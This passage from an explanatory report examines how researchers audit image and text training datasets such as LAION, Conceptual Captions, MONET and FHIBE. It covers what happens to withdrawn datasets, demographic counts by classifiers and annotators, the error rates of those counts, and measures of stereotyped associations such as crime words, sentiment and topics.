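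Searching for whole words could still produce false matches, since "adult" is also a clothing size and a shop might sell an adult nun costume. The check also lacks a baseline, such as the rate for all captions or for a word like "German", so it is unclear how unusual 34.1% is. An auditor could settle most of this with little work by repeating the search with whole words, running it on random captions, and looking at a few hundred of the flagged pictures.

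The percentages therefore do not measure the share of these images that are pornographic. The result for "Latina" looks the most reliable, because 17.6% of the captions had both a listed term and a tag of "unsure" or unsafe. Even that is only a rough indication, as "unsure" does not mean unsafe. Still, the check weakens the objection somewhat. Terms such as "porn" and "sex" are in the captions and links whether or not CLIP does the searching, and the pornographic images were in the dataset however the search page ranked them.

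### Presence and prevalence

A hand search can prove that a dataset contains something. Finding a single slur in a list of labels is enough, and sampling error does not apply. A hand search cannot measure how common such material is, because the auditor went looking for it and the search tool's ranking determined which results appeared first. It also cannot prove that something is absent. Auditors find only what they think to search for, usually in languages they know, and they may not recognize a slur that is common in another country.

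Impressions from browsing can also be too sweeping. Luccioni and Crawford report that ImageNet's "rapper" category contains only images of Black men. Yang and colleagues had crowdworkers label 100 random pictures from the category, and the workers marked 66.4% as showing someone with dark skin. The two findings do not strictly contradict each other, because skin colour is not the same as race, but the count suggests a more mixed category. Researchers later used classifiers to estimate how common hate speech is in LAION's captions.

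### What happens to withdrawn datasets

When an audit finds serious problems, the makers may withdraw the dataset, but this does not remove it from use. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan studied two collections that had gone offline in April 2019. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's set of about 10 million photographs of 100,000 people, and DukeMTMC was surveillance footage of students at Duke University. They found that MS-Celeb-1M was still available in full from two file-sharing and archive sites. They found no remaining copy of the original DukeMTMC, but other researchers had built new datasets from both collections, and seven of these still offered original images. They also found 20 online repositories of models trained on MS-Celeb-1M.

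Researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and their derivatives. Peng and colleagues read a fifth of the papers that cited any of them. Among those published in 2020, they counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC, which suggests roughly 270 and 365 uses across all the citing papers from that year. They regard their counts as lower bounds because they could not find every derivative and did not study use outside published research.

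Part of the problem was that neither withdrawal came with a clear official request to stop using the data. Microsoft told a journalist that it had taken MS-Celeb-1M down "because the research challenge is over". The licence, which disappeared along with the website, had forbidden anyone to pass the data on and limited its use to non-commercial research. Only 3 of the 21 repositories of trained models that Peng and colleagues examined included the non-commercial limit. The makers of Tiny Images were much clearer, but some of their pictures remain in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small and very popular datasets whose makers gave the pictures new labels.

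Replacing a dataset with a cleaner version has not worked much better. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a large public library of image models, all trained on versions of the full ImageNet. Only one had used the cleaner, reduced version from 2021. Another 24 had used the 2011 version, which is no longer on the official website, and 38 had used versions that companies had made for themselves. Only 20 of the 65 models came out after the cleaner version did, but even among those, just one used it.

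The cleaned version kept 25,593 images from categories that the team had removed. Many pictures had more than one label, so deleting a category did not always delete its pictures. Some images that had been under "cover girl" remained under "G-string".

Some of the strongest critics of these datasets oppose withdrawing them. Crawford and Paglen point out that models trained on a deleted dataset stay in use, but researchers can no longer trace the source of the models' faults. Birhane and colleagues wanted LAION-400M to remain open to researchers under a stricter licence, partly because companies keep comparable datasets hidden. They acknowledge that this does not protect the rights of the people pictured, who never consented and whose images stay in circulation. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) proposes a central repository that would archive datasets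 and record changes and withdrawals. Researchers could then check whether a dataset had been withdrawn before using it, but the repository would have no control over copies on file-sharing sites.

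## Counting people by perceived gender and race in images

Auditors count the people in a dataset who look like women, or who look Black. In an early and influential count, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru studied two benchmarks, small collections of faces that researchers use to test software. They recorded each person's skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use and which runs from 1 (palest) to 6 (darkest). People with types 1 to 3 made up 79.6% of one benchmark and 86.2% of the other. Buolamwini and Gebru then assembled a more balanced set of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe and ran three companies' gender classifiers on it. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

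The make-up of a benchmark matters because it can hide errors like these. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 1% of lighter-skinned people and 20% of darker-skinned people. On a benchmark that is 86.2% lighter-skinned, its overall error rate is 0.862 × 1% + 0.138 × 20%, or about 3.6%, which looks low.

For LAION-400M, Girrbach and colleagues had to automate every step of the count, and each step affects the result.

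### Finding the people

The person detector drew about 277 million boxes around people (267 million according to an appendix to the paper). If it missed one group more often than another, it would skew the count before any labelling began, so Girrbach and colleagues tested it on two datasets in which human annotators had already marked and described people. It found 98% of the marked people in the first dataset and 95% in the second. It did better on men and people labelled White in the first, and on women and people with darker skin in the second. These differences were small and in opposite directions, so the detector probably has no consistent bias.

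Many of the people in LAION-400M's pictures are small, because the pictures measure only 256 by 256 pixels. To find the size below which gender labels become unreliable, the researchers took 1,286 pictures of people whose perceived gender human annotators had recorded. They shrank the pictures in steps and had a model label the gender at each size. The model reached 90% accuracy and a kappa above 0.8 once the shorter side measured 30 pixels, so they discarded every bounding box with a side shorter than that. This removed at least a quarter of the boxes, presumably many of them around people in crowds and backgrounds, and left 199,931,986 boxes in 107.5 million images.

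The researchers chose the minimum box size by testing gender alone. If a box 30 pixels wide contains a whole person, the face may be only ten pixels across. Hair and clothing can still suggest a gender at that size, but there is much less to suggest a race.

### Training a classifier on cases where models agree

Girrbach and colleagues trained their own small classifiers because some boxes contain two people and others show only an arm or a back. The training examples came from three larger models that can answer questions about pictures: InternVL3, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6.

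For gender, each of the three models labelled the same three million boxes as showing only men, only women, both, or unclear. The researchers instructed the models to choose a gender only if there were visual cues, and shuffled the options each time because such models tend to pick particular answer letters more often. All three models gave the same label for 73% of the boxes. The researchers drew 25,000 examples per label from these, but pictures of both men and women were so scarce that for this label they replaced one of the models and accepted some examples on which only two of the three matched. They trained the classifier on 80% of the examples and kept the rest for tuning and testing.

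For race, the researchers also used the image captions. They searched these for country names and other terms linked to seven categories: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They then drew a million person boxes per category from the matching images and had the same three models label them. A box became a candidate for training only if all three models chose the category that matched the caption. For example, all three had to label a person in a picture captioned "India" as South Asian. About 335,000 of the million boxes for "Black" passed this test, but only 26,809 of the million for "Latino" did.

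The rule removes a lot of noise, since a caption that mentions Mexico may belong to a photograph of a German tourist. But it also removes people whose appearance does not match what the models associate with a given place. The list of countries also causes problems. For example, it puts the Caribbean under "Latino", so a Black woman in a picture captioned "Jamaica" could enter the training data through that word only if all three models labeled her Latino. Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their choices about countries are subjective.

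The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of test examples selected in the same way, and the race classifier on about 87%. Both figures are probably too high for the dataset as a whole, because the test and training examples left out nearly all the cases on which the models disagreed. The race classifier recognised 91% of the Latino examples but only 84% of the Southeast Asian ones. People often confuse Latino with White, so the 91% would be surprising if 97% of the Latino candidates had not already dropped out. The gender classifier was 95% and 90% accurate on two outside datasets with human labels. The researchers looked at disagreements in the second dataset and concluded that about a tenth of its human labels were probably wrong.

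### Who is in LAION-400M

Of the boxes, 42% show men, 35% show women, and about 23% are unclear or contain both. Only 17% of the images show men and women together. Girrbach and colleagues point out that this makes it easier for a model to learn links between words and gender, because a caption describes the whole image, which usually shows only one gender.

White is the largest perceived racial group at about 28%, roughly four times the size of the next largest, Black. Southeast Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern people each appear in a small fraction of the images. The classifier labelled race as unclear for more than half of the boxes.

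White people make up at least 56% of the boxes that received a race label, so it would be wrong to conclude that 72% of the people are not White. The unclear boxes may also have a different mix from the rest. In tests, the classifier labelled White people as unclear more often than other groups, so Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the true White share is even higher than their count. They also found signs that the classifier may put more Black people in the unclear category. White people almost certainly outnumber Black people in the images, but the ratio of four to one is only approximate.

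### Faces in LAION-5B

In *Unmasking LAION-5B*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026) counted faces instead of whole people. They drew about a million links from the English and multilingual parts of a 2024 version of LAION-5B, from which LAION had removed some harmful material. Only 46% of the links still led to the original picture. A face detector found 79,902 faces at least 48 pixels on each side, and two widely used classifiers, FairFace and DeepFace, labelled each one by age, gender and race.

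FairFace and DeepFace both put the White share at 50 to 60%, about twice the figure for LAION-400M. Much of the difference arises because they assign every face to a racial group, while Girrbach and colleagues' classifier also had an "unclear" label. Excluding the unclear boxes raises LAION-400M's White share to at least 56%, which is in the same range.

The results for gender are less consistent. FairFace labelled 57 to 61% of the faces male, depending on the part of the dataset, while DeepFace labelled more than 70% male. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues calculate a margin of error of at most 0.51 percentage points, but this covers only random sampling error. The two classifiers differ by at least nine points on the same faces, so the choice of classifier matters far more here than sample size. The margin also excludes any bias from the missing 54% of links.

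FairFace's published accuracy on race is 93.7% for White faces and 75.4% for others. If exactly half the faces in a dataset were White, FairFace could label anywhere from 47% to 59% of them White, depending on how many faces from other groups it mislabeled as White. Errors of this size would not change the finding that White people are the largest group. The figures for smaller groups are less reliable, and some differ between classifiers. FairFace labeled more faces Middle Eastern and fewer Asian than DeepFace did.

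Dominguez-Catena and colleagues also examined combinations of groups with a measure called Ducher's Z. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of two groups and *p*₁₂ is the share of people who belong to both, then for a combination that is more common than expected

*Z* = (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂) / (min(*p*₁, *p*₂) − *p*₁*p*₂)

Z is 0 if the two traits are unrelated and 1 if they overlap as much as possible. A similar formula gives values down to −1 for combinations that are rarer than expected. With FairFace's labels, Z was 0.35 for women in their twenties. Suppose women are 40% of the faces and people in their twenties are 30%. If the two traits were unrelated, women in their twenties would be 12% of the faces, and the maximum is 30%. A Z of 0.35 means their share is 35% of the way from 12% to 30%, which is 18.3%, so women would be 61% of the people in their twenties.

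In both classifiers' results, women are over-represented among younger people and under-represented among older people, with the change at age 30 for FairFace and 40 for DeepFace. Middle Eastern women are also under-represented in both. Black women are slightly over-represented according to FairFace but under-represented according to DeepFace, a conflict that an audit using only one classifier would have missed.

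### A count by human annotators

Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had people label images from Google's Conceptual Captions, a scraped dataset of about 3.3 million images with captions. A detector drew boxes around people, and the researchers removed the bad boxes by hand. Three crowdworkers then labelled each of the remaining 35,347 people, and the researchers kept the majority label. The workers saw only the cropped person when judging gender, age, skin type and ethnicity, so that the surroundings would not influence them.

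Men made up 63.6% of the people and women 35.1%. The workers labelled 62.5% of the people as White, and no other group exceeded 10%. There were 13,651 White men but only 823 Black women. In *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*, Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) suggest measuring balance by dividing the share of the smallest combined group by that of the largest, so that 1 means perfect balance. Conceptual Captions would score at most 0.06 for gender and ethnicity together. The measure is strict because a single empty combination reduces the score to zero.

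Garcia and colleagues conclude that their scraped dataset, Conceptual Captions, is less balanced than the hand-annotated MS-COCO, because men lead women by 28.5 percentage points in Conceptual Captions and by 23.7 in MS-COCO. But about 29% of the people in MS-COCO had neither label, which shrinks the gap when it is measured as a share of everyone. Among people labelled as men or women, women are 33.3% in MS-COCO and 35.6% in Conceptual Captions, so the scraped dataset is slightly more balanced. The comparison of skin types also reverses, since darker-skinned people are 11.7% of those with a skin label in MS-COCO and 16.5% in Conceptual Captions. An audit should therefore report how many people it left unlabelled and give shares both with and without them.

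### A dataset whose makers audited it themselves

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of 103.8 million images, 46.3 million of them from the English part of LAION-5B, along with a demographic audit. A single model, Qwen3-VL, labelled a random sample of about five million images. It was instructed to look for concrete visual evidence, such as local dress or signs, and to answer "unknown" if there was none. Aubin and colleagues leave checks by people or other models to future work, so the accuracy of the labels is unknown.

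European and North American settings dominate, and most of the people shown are adults. But gender is roughly balanced, which none of the other audits found.

| Dataset | What the auditors counted | Source of labels | Men | Women | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 199.9 million people | Classifiers that could answer "unclear" | 42% | 35% | 28% |
| LAION-5B | 79,902 faces | FairFace | 57–61% | 39–43% | 50–60% |
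| LAION-5B | The same faces | DeepFace | Over 70% | Under 30% | 50–60% |
| Conceptual Captions | 35,347 people | Crowdworkers | 63.6% | 35.1% | 62.5% |
| MONET | About 5 million images | One general model | Roughly equal | Roughly equal | Not measured |

Part of the explanation may be that Aubin and colleagues recorded the predominant gender of each image, so a photograph of eleven male footballers counts once rather than eleven times. In LAION-400M, too, the gap between men and women is smaller among images that show only one gender than among individual people. MONET also excludes low-resolution pictures and those with a low score for visual appeal, which could favour fashion and portrait photographs. About 13% of its images are synthetic. Running the same model on unfiltered LAION images would show whether the filters changed the balance.

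The skin-type results also conflict. In MONET, types 3 and 4 are the most common and types 1 and 2 are under-represented, whereas Garcia and colleagues' crowdworkers assigned type 2 to 47.1% of the people in Conceptual Captions. The datasets differ, but the crowdworkers also disagreed with one another, which suggests that the labelling accounts for part of the conflict.

### What disagreement says about the categories

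In Girrbach and colleagues' check of 648 images, the gender classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes chose a gender from clothing when the person was mostly hidden and the two human annotators had answered "unclear". On race, the annotators agreed with each other (kappa 0.654) only slightly more than the classifier agreed with them (0.638).

Race is harder to judge from a picture than the number of people in it, and the two annotators disagreed often enough to limit the score a classifier could reach. A classifier that copied the first annotator perfectly would still score only 0.654 against the second, so a better model could hardly improve the result. Both the classifier and the annotators had trouble distinguishing White, Latino and Middle Eastern people from one another, and East Asian from Southeast Asian people. The categories are part of the problem because they mix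 colour ("Black" and "White"), geography ("Southeast Asian") and ethnicity ("Latino"), and Latino people may also be Black or White.

Even 0.654 is probably flattering, since the researchers chose the 648 images to cover all the classifier's labels evenly. Garcia and colleagues measured agreement among their crowdworkers with Fleiss' kappa, a version of the statistic for more than two raters:

| Attribute | All three workers agreed | Fleiss' kappa |
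|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.5% | 0.89 |
| Ethnicity | 50.9% | 0.41 |
| Skin type, six levels | 27.1% | 0.24 |
| Skin type, lighter or darker | 80.0% | 0.59 |

The workers agreed even less on skin type than on race, probably because lighting changes how skin looks and neighbouring types are hard to tell apart. Merging the six types into two raised agreement but lost detail. About 74% of the workers were from the United States and 20% from India, and only 14% reported having skin of types 4 to 6. Garcia and colleagues suspect that workers with similar backgrounds agreed more on ethnicity than a more varied group would have. The labels therefore record how people look to a mostly American group, and annotators in Brazil or Lebanon might label the same people differently.

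### Errors are worst for small groups

False positives can swamp a small group just as they swamp rare hateful texts. Suppose a group makes up 1% of the people in a dataset, and a classifier finds 90% of them but also assigns the label to 3% of everyone else. The measured share is

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.03 = 0.0387

or about 3.9%, nearly four times the truth. Fewer than a quarter of the people with the label belong to the group. If the true share doubled to 2%, the measured share would rise only to about 4.7%, and if the group were missing altogether the audit would still report 3%. A comparison of two datasets could easily miss a large difference.

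An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for them. If *m* is the measured share, *s* the proportion of the group that the classifier finds and *f* the false positive rate, the true share is

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example this gives (0.0387 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or 1%, which is the correct share. But the correction is very sensitive to the false positive rate, *f*. If the auditor assumed a rate of 2.5%, the formula would give about 1.6%, and at 3.5% it would give about 0.4%. By the sample-size formula given earlier, measuring a false positive rate of 3% to within half a percentage point takes about 4,500 people from outside the group. Girrbach and colleagues' human check had 648 images for all seven categories together, which is enough for the broad picture but not for exact shares of the rarest groups.

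The correction also assumes that each person has a correct label. These human annotators agree so little on race that *f* depends on whose labels the auditor treats as the truth.

### The case against labels based on appearance

Even accurate labels are open to the objection that they harden social categories. A label such as "Middle Eastern" is a guess based on shaky categories, but in a table next to 200 million others it looks like a fact, and later researchers may train and test their own models on it. The seven categories also can't represent people who fit none of them or more than one. And a police force or an advertiser could use a classifier that sorts strangers by race.

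Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that race is a social construct with no basis in genetic variation, that labels based on looks can misgender people, and that using only two gender labels contributes to the erasure of non-binary people. They kept to two because photographs give little evidence of a non-binary identity, and because human annotators in another dataset had chosen "non-binary" for less than 1% of people. That figure is weak evidence of how many non-binary people there are, since those annotators were also judging by appearance. Adding a third label would not help much, because it would count people who look unconventional and miss the non-binary people who do not.

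They defend the labels mainly by arguing that models have already learned stereotypes from these pictures, and that nobody can trace the source of those stereotypes without labels. They add that race affects people's lives whatever its basis in biology. This is a good argument when the harm depends on appearance. For instance, an auditor checking whether captions about crime accompany pictures of people who look Black needs to know how the people look, and their own description of themselves would be less useful. The argument is weaker when the auditor wants to know whether a community is present in the data at all.

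It is also a better justification for publishing totals than for publishing labels for each person. The researchers restrict access to the gender and race labels, and forbid their use for surveillance, predictive policing, identification or commercial profiling. But they planned to publicly release another model's descriptions of each person, which often contain the same information. One published example begins by calling the person a woman, and another describes a person in "traditional Middle Eastern attire". Anyone could recover many of the restricted labels by searching the descriptions for words like these.

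In MONET's datasheet, Aubin and colleagues also prohibit using the dataset for surveillance or for targeting people by demographic group, but they released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restriction. In both cases the safeguards depend largely on users' good faith.

### Asking people to describe themselves

Researchers can instead ask people who they are and whether they want to be in the dataset. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) did this at Sony AI to build the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which they describe in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. FHIBE contains 10,318 images of more than 1,900 people, according to Biometric Update's *Sony AI releases benchmark testing database for computer vision fairness testing*. Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly* reports that the participants came from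 81 countries or regions and were told about the project's risks before they agreed to take part. They gave their own age, pronouns and ancestry, and they can have their pictures removed.

Self-reports avoid the guesswork and allow non-binary people to be counted, but they do not scale to large datasets. LAION-400M has about 19,000 person boxes for every picture in FHIBE. FHIBE includes an average of about 24 people per country or region, too few to say much about differences within each one. Even at this size, it was difficult and expensive to make, according to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025), a press summary in Japanese. Asking the people in a web-scraped dataset to describe themselves is hardly possible, since nobody knows who most of them are.

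Sony made FHIBE to evaluate the fairness and robustness of computer vision systems, according to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025). Researchers can use it to find out whether a model fails for some groups, but not to find out who is in LAION.

FHIBE could still make the large counts more trustworthy. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues say that separating bias in the data from bias in the classifiers will require checks against self-reported or human labels. An auditor could run a classifier on FHIBE's pictures, compare the results with what the participants said about themselves, and put the error rates into the correction formula. These rates might be too low for LAION, where many people are small, blurred or half hidden. They would also be imprecise for small groups, because 1% of the participants is only about 19 people. The auditor would also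 have to match the participants' ancestry to the classifier's racial categories, and someone with grandparents from three continents may not fit any of them well.

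## Measuring what groups are associated with

Suppose a developer finds that a dataset contains few Middle Eastern people and adds a million news photographs from Iraq and Syria. The group's share rises, but many of the new captions mention bombs, soldiers and arrests. An auditor who only counted people would record an improvement and miss these harmful associations. To find them, the auditor has to measure which words, tones and topics accompany each group.

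### Relative change and pointwise mutual information

If P(*g*) is a group's overall share and P(*g* | *w*) its share of the items with the word *w*, the relative change from the nurse example is

Δ = P(*g* | *w*) / P(*g*) − 1

The measure is easy to read, but its scale is uneven. Doubling a share gives +100%, while halving it gives −50%. The highest possible value is 1 / P(*g*) − 1, so a group that makes up half the dataset can reach at most +100%, and one that makes up 2% can reach +4,900%. A very high percentage for a small group may be based on few pictures.

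Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a group and a word occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(*g*, *w*) = log [ P(*g*, *w*) / (P(*g*) P(*w*)) ]

If 5,000 of 100,000 images show the group, 2,000 have text that mentions cricket and 400 do both, the shares are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.004. The ratio is 0.004 / (0.05 × 0.02) = 4, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, about 1.39. A PMI of 0 means no association. If the two occur together twice as often as expected by chance, the PMI is +0.69, and if they do so half as often, it is −0.69.

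The two measures contain the same information, because P(*g*, *w*) / P(*w*) is P(*g* | *w*), so PMI equals log(1 + Δ). In the cricket example Δ is +300%, so the ratio 1 + Δ is 4, and the group is four times as common among cricket pictures as in the whole dataset. Cricket is likewise four times as common among the group's pictures as in the whole dataset. Both measures are unreliable for rare words. If only two images mention a sport and one of them shows the group, that single picture makes the ratio 10.

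### Crime words in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues retrieved every LAION-400M image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words, such as "burglar", "fraud", "arrest" and "terrorist". They dropped images in which gender or race was mixed or unclear, then calculated each group's relative change. They had built the word list by expanding on a taxonomy of 374 potentially biased words from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Hamidieh and colleagues took their words from earlier research and from suggestions by the language model GPT-3.5, keeping about 40% of the suggestions. They acknowledge that their choices lean towards Western concerns.

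Men appeared with crime words 57% more often than their baseline share predicts. Middle Eastern people appeared with them 206% more often than predicted, Black people 51%, Southeast Asian people 20%, Latino people 19% and South Asian people 13%. White and East Asian people each appeared with them 22% less often than predicted.

Dividing one group's ratio by another's compares the two groups. Crime captions are about twice as common for images of Black people as for images of White people (1.51 / 0.78), and about four times as common for images of Middle Eastern people (3.06 / 0.78). The crime images still show roughly twice as many White people as Black people, because the dataset as a whole has four times as many.

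The result for men also holds when crime words are tested individually. Girrbach and colleagues tested the 59 that occur at least 100 times, and all except "felony" were associated more with men. But so were most of the 42 personality traits they tested. Part of the 57% may therefore reflect a general tendency for captions that characterise people to accompany pictures of men.

### Testing the crime result

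Some of the words are poor evidence of crime. Girrbach and colleagues removed ambiguous words such as "insane", but "battery", "poaching" and "conviction" stayed on the list. "Assassin" also matches the video game series *Assassin's Creed*, and "gangster" matches many films. Only pictures with people are counted, so an advert for a phone battery affects the results only if it shows a person.

A bigger difficulty is that a caption describes the whole image, not one person. The words "arrest", "warrant" and "prosecution" fit pictures of police officers and lawyers as well as suspects, and a caption about a homicide may accompany a portrait of the victim. Restricting the count to images of one gender or race only partly helps. Girrbach and colleagues count an image as male if everyone in it is either male or of unclear gender, so a photograph of a policeman leading away someone under a blanket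 counts as an image of men. The figures measure how often a group appears in images whose captions mention crime, and nobody has counted how often a caption calls the person in the picture a criminal.

News photographs could produce much of the racial pattern. Suppose that 5% of captions on news sites contain a crime word, compared with 0.5% of captions elsewhere, regardless of who is in the picture. If 40% of one group's pictures come from news sites but only 10% of everyone else's do, crime words appear in 2.3% of the group's captions and 0.95% of everyone else's. An audit would find crime words more than twice as often in the group's captions, even though the rate on each kind of site is the same for everyone.

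Girrbach and colleagues come closest to this explanation when they remark that images of Middle Eastern-looking people often contain signs of armed conflict. They noticed this in descriptions of each person that another model, InternVL3-8B, wrote from the pictures. Only 0.1% to 0.3% of these descriptions contain a crime word, but the rate is twice as high for people labelled Middle Eastern as for people labelled White. Part of the pattern therefore seems to come from the pictures, though InternVL3-8B may have added it. Girrbach and colleagues concede that these two sources are hard to separate.

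An auditor could test the news explanation with fairly little work by using LAION's links to sort the images by website, then repeating the count without news sites and photo agencies. The auditor could also leave out "terrorist", which news reports often use about the Middle East, to see how much of the 206% remains.

Even if news turns out to be the cause, a model trained on the pairs still encounters the association, because it receives the picture and the caption but not the editor's reasons. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. Deleting captions with crime words would remove accurate reporting, and adding ordinary pictures of Middle Eastern people at work or on holiday would probably do more good.

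Errors in the race labels could make the measured association too weak or too strong. If half the people labelled Middle Eastern belonged to other groups and had average captions, they would dilute the association, and the true figure for the remaining half would be about +412%. But if the classifier tends to label men in desert uniforms as Middle Eastern, the errors create part of the association. Checking a few hundred of the crime images by hand would help to distinguish these cases.

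### Negative and positive captions

Girrbach and colleagues scored the tone of the captions with VADER, a program that looks up individual words in a dictionary of positive and negative ratings and combines the ratings into a score from −1 to 1. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% for images of women. The average score was 0.06 for men and 0.12 for women. Captions for images of Middle Eastern people had the highest negative share, 40%, and the lowest average score, 0.03. Those for images of White and Southeast Asian people had the highest average scores, about 0.11.

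A word-based score does not account for a caption's purpose. Adverts for clothes and cosmetics are full of words such as "beautiful" and "perfect", and many of them show women, which may explain much of the gender difference. Captions of women also score higher than captions of men for hate speech, so a high sentiment score does not guarantee respectful treatment. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the analysis with a trained sentiment classifier and found a gender difference in the same direction. They report this check only for gender, so the evidence for racial differences comes from VADER alone.

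### Topics in the pictures

An auditor who looks for crime words is testing an association they already suspect. To look for associations nobody had thought of, Girrbach and colleagues turned InternVL3-8B's descriptions of some 200 million people into vectors and trained sparse autoencoders on those vectors. A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild each vector from a few features chosen from a very large set. Because only a few features can be active at once, each tends to stand for one recurring theme, such as cricket.

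They matched each feature to the five closest of 2,392 topics, taken from Google's content categories and a standard list of news topics. They then counted how often each feature was active for each of 14 combinations of gender and race, and calculated the PMI between groups and topics. The results depended on how they grouped similar topics, so they added up the scores over 20 groupings and averaged over 24 autoencoders. The totals are good for ranking topics but cannot be converted back into ratios.

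| Perceived race | Leading topics for men | Leading topics for women |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Basketball, football, assault and injury | Gymnastics, poverty and hunger, skin and beauty |
| East Asian | Comics, video games, martial arts | Comics, Chinese culture, school |
| Latino | Bull and horse riding, luxury cars, soccer | Motorcycling, nutrition, women's rights |
| Middle Eastern | Islam, weapons, military | Islam, data protection, archaeology |
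| South Asian | Kabaddi, cricket, Indian religions | Indian religions, kabaddi, traditional music |
| Southeast Asian | Buddhism, martial arts, work | Fruit and vegetables, markets, natural medicine |
| White | Men's health, ice hockey, ageing | Beauty pageants, pregnancy, flowers |

"Assault" ranks fourth for Black men, after three ball sports, and "firearms & weapons" ranks second for Middle Eastern men. Girrbach and colleagues object that such topics portray the Middle East as a war zone and Southeast Asia as underdeveloped. They think the general topics for White people suggest that the dataset treats White people as the default. White people's scores are also low, peaking at 0.80, against 2.30 for Middle Eastern women, but a large group cannot rise as far above its baseline as a small one can.

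The associations between race and cultural topics are partly circular, because the race classifier was trained on images whose captions named a country or ethnicity. A classifier trained on pictures of people captioned "India" may learn to recognise saris as well as faces. It would then label a woman in a sari South Asian, InternVL3-8B would describe the sari, and the analysis would associate South Asian women with Indian culture. Girrbach and colleagues say that these topics are "not entirely unexpected" for this reason. The topics of markets and poverty are less affected, but they could be affected too if the training pictures for some countries showed mostly markets. Labelling race from cropped faces alone and rerunning the analysis would be one way to check.

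Some topics are odd. Girrbach and colleagues discarded "java (programming language)" for Southeast Asian people because it stood for the Indonesian island, and they could not explain "volcanic eruption" for Black women. "Curling", the second topic for Black women, may refer to hair rather than the sport. The list is useful for finding possible stereotypes, but an auditor should look at the pictures behind a topic before reporting it as one.

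### Emotions in LAION-5B's faces

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used another classifier, Emo-AffectNet, to label the facial expressions in their 79,902 faces from LAION-5B. It labelled most of the faces happy or neutral. The researchers measured associations between expressions and demographic groups with Ducher's Z, which they had also used for combinations of age, gender and race. With FairFace's gender labels, Z was 0.42 between men and anger, and 0.19 between women and happiness.

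Suppose 60% of the faces are male and 5% are angry. With a Z of 0.42, 77% of the angry faces would be male. If 40% of the faces are happy, 51% of the happy faces would be female, compared with 40% of all faces.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues resampled their data 1,000 times to see how much the values varied, and the 95% interval for men and anger was only 0.40 to 0.43. This shows that the result is not due to chance but does not test the emotion labels. Emo-AffectNet, which produced those labels, reached only 66.4% accuracy on its own test set, and it may tend to mistake neutral male faces for angry ones. Using DeepFace's gender labels gave an association in the same direction, but that check used the same emotion labels.

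Age may also account for part of the difference. The women in the dataset are younger than the men, and people under 30 appear less often among the angry faces. Comparing men and women of the same age would show how much of the association remains. The differences by race were small and depended on the classifier.

### Words for sexual identity

Díaz and colleagues found that the words most strongly linked to each queer identity term they analysed in LAION-400M were mostly other queer identity terms. The sexual topics mentioned earlier were also strongly linked to "transsexual", a term they note is generally derogatory.

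The same was true of "heterosexuality", whose most frequent topic was "LGBT Porn". This complicates the finding, because it suggests that a word for any sexual orientation tends to attract sexual content. The dataset may still portray gay and straight people differently, because the audit measures how these words are used in captions, which can differ a good deal from how the pictures show the people. A wedding photograph of a man and a woman rarely has "heterosexual" in its caption, so a search for that word misses nearly all the ordinary pictures of straight couples. The caption of a wedding photograph of two women is more likely to mention that they are lesbians, but a search for "lesbian" would miss a photograph captioned only "Anna and Maria's wedding". Díaz and colleagues also don't report accuracy figures for their topic and image classifiers.

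### Identity words in text

In text, auditors count the words that name a group and examine the words nearby. Male words usually outnumber female ones, as with the pronouns in C4. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) compared two small collections. One was the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, transcribed speech and similar material. The other was a reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018.

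| Words for | BabyLM | BERT reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 2.07% | 1.83% |
| Women | 1.03% | 1.30% |
| White people | 0.049% | 0.067% |
| Black people | 0.035% | 0.062% |
| Asian people | 0.014% | 0.034% |
| Christians | 0.034% | 0.065% |
| Muslims | 0.007% | 0.028% |
| Jews | 0.008% | 0.007% |

English-language writers often mention a person's race only when the person is not White, so counts of racial terms miss most White people in a text. Words for Black people are almost as common as words for White people in the BERT reconstruction, but this doesn't show that the texts discuss equal numbers of each. Counts of identity words are therefore a poor guide to how many people from each group appear in a dataset, and are more useful as a starting point for studying how those groups are portrayed.

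*The Pile* (2021) measured which words appear near mentions of racial groups in the large English text collection of the same name. Because "black" and "white" usually refer to colours, it searched for phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". The four words most skewed towards "black" were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The average tone of the nearby words was negative for every racial group and lowest for "black", at −0.15. The paper suggests that news reports, which often describe suspects by race, may explain the negative tone.

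Some of these associations may instead come from articles that report or condemn racism, which also contain many negative words. "Unarmed" probably comes largely from reports of police shootings, and "civil" from "civil rights". Counting nearby words cannot distinguish these articles from racist ones.

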